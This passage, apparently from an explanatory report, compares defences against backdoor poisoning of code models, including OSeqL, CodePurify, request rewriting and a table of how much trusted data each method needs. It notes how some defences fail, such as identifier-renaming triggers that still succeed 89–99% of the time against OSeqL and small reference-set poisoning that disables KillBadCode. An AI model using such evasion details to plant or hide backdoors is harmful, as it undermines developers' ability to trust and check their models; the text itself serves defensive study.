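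In tests on defect and clone detection, OSeqL identified the line containing the trigger in 98% of the poisoned inputs on average. It also flagged 55% of the clean inputs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection. Even at the lower rate, if one input in 1,000 contained a trigger, a reviewer would examine about 550 false alarms for each real one. In defect detection, 39% of the false alarms were lines containing only a curly brace, which the developer can filter out automatically.

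The recall figure also comes from a test that favoured OSeqL. All the triggers were single lines of dead code, and Hussain and colleagues tested only poisoned inputs that had already fooled the model. When the CodePurify team tried OSeqL on triggers made by renaming identifiers, attacks still succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, because removing one line leaves the name in place wherever else it appears.

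A language model can also rewrite each request before it reaches the code model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tried this on Lyra with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rewriting reduced attack success to 0–10%, but it also lowered BLEU from 56–76 to 38–44. The developer also has to trust the rewriting model.

### How much trusted data is left

| Method | Tested on | Clean samples needed to run it | Other things to trust or check |
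|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | Code | None | The pretrained model, and a validation set for choosing α |
| MeCa | Images | None | Settings chosen on known attacks |
| Partition and voting | Guarantee follows from arithmetic | None | Any model that all the voters start from |
| CodePurify | Code | A labelled validation set | The model that fills the gaps |
| OSeqL | Code | None | The person who reviews the flagged lines |
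| Rewriting requests | Descriptions of code | None | The model that rewrites them |

These needs are smaller than those of defences built on a reference set, and mistakes often do less damage. Poisoning 0.5% of the reference set disabled KillBadCode, whereas CodePurify uses clean samples only to choose a threshold. Suppose the developer sets it to flag the 50 lowest-scoring samples out of 1,000. If five of the 1,000 are poisoned and score lowest, the threshold flags only 45 of the 995 clean samples. The false positive rate falls from about 5% to 4.5%, and the check works much as before.

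The vulnerability scanner from 2026 does need clean prompts, but so few that a security specialist could write them by hand.

All of these methods still require a trusted test set to check whether the model remains useful, but it can be much smaller than a reference set. If two people each spend two minutes on every sample, reviewing 200 samples takes about 13 person-hours. If one sample in 1,000 is poisoned, a random draw of 200 has an 82% chance of being entirely clean even before review. However, a test this small is imprecise. If a model gets 75% of the 200 right, its true accuracy could be about six points higher or lower, so the test would reveal serious damage but could miss a loss of a few points.
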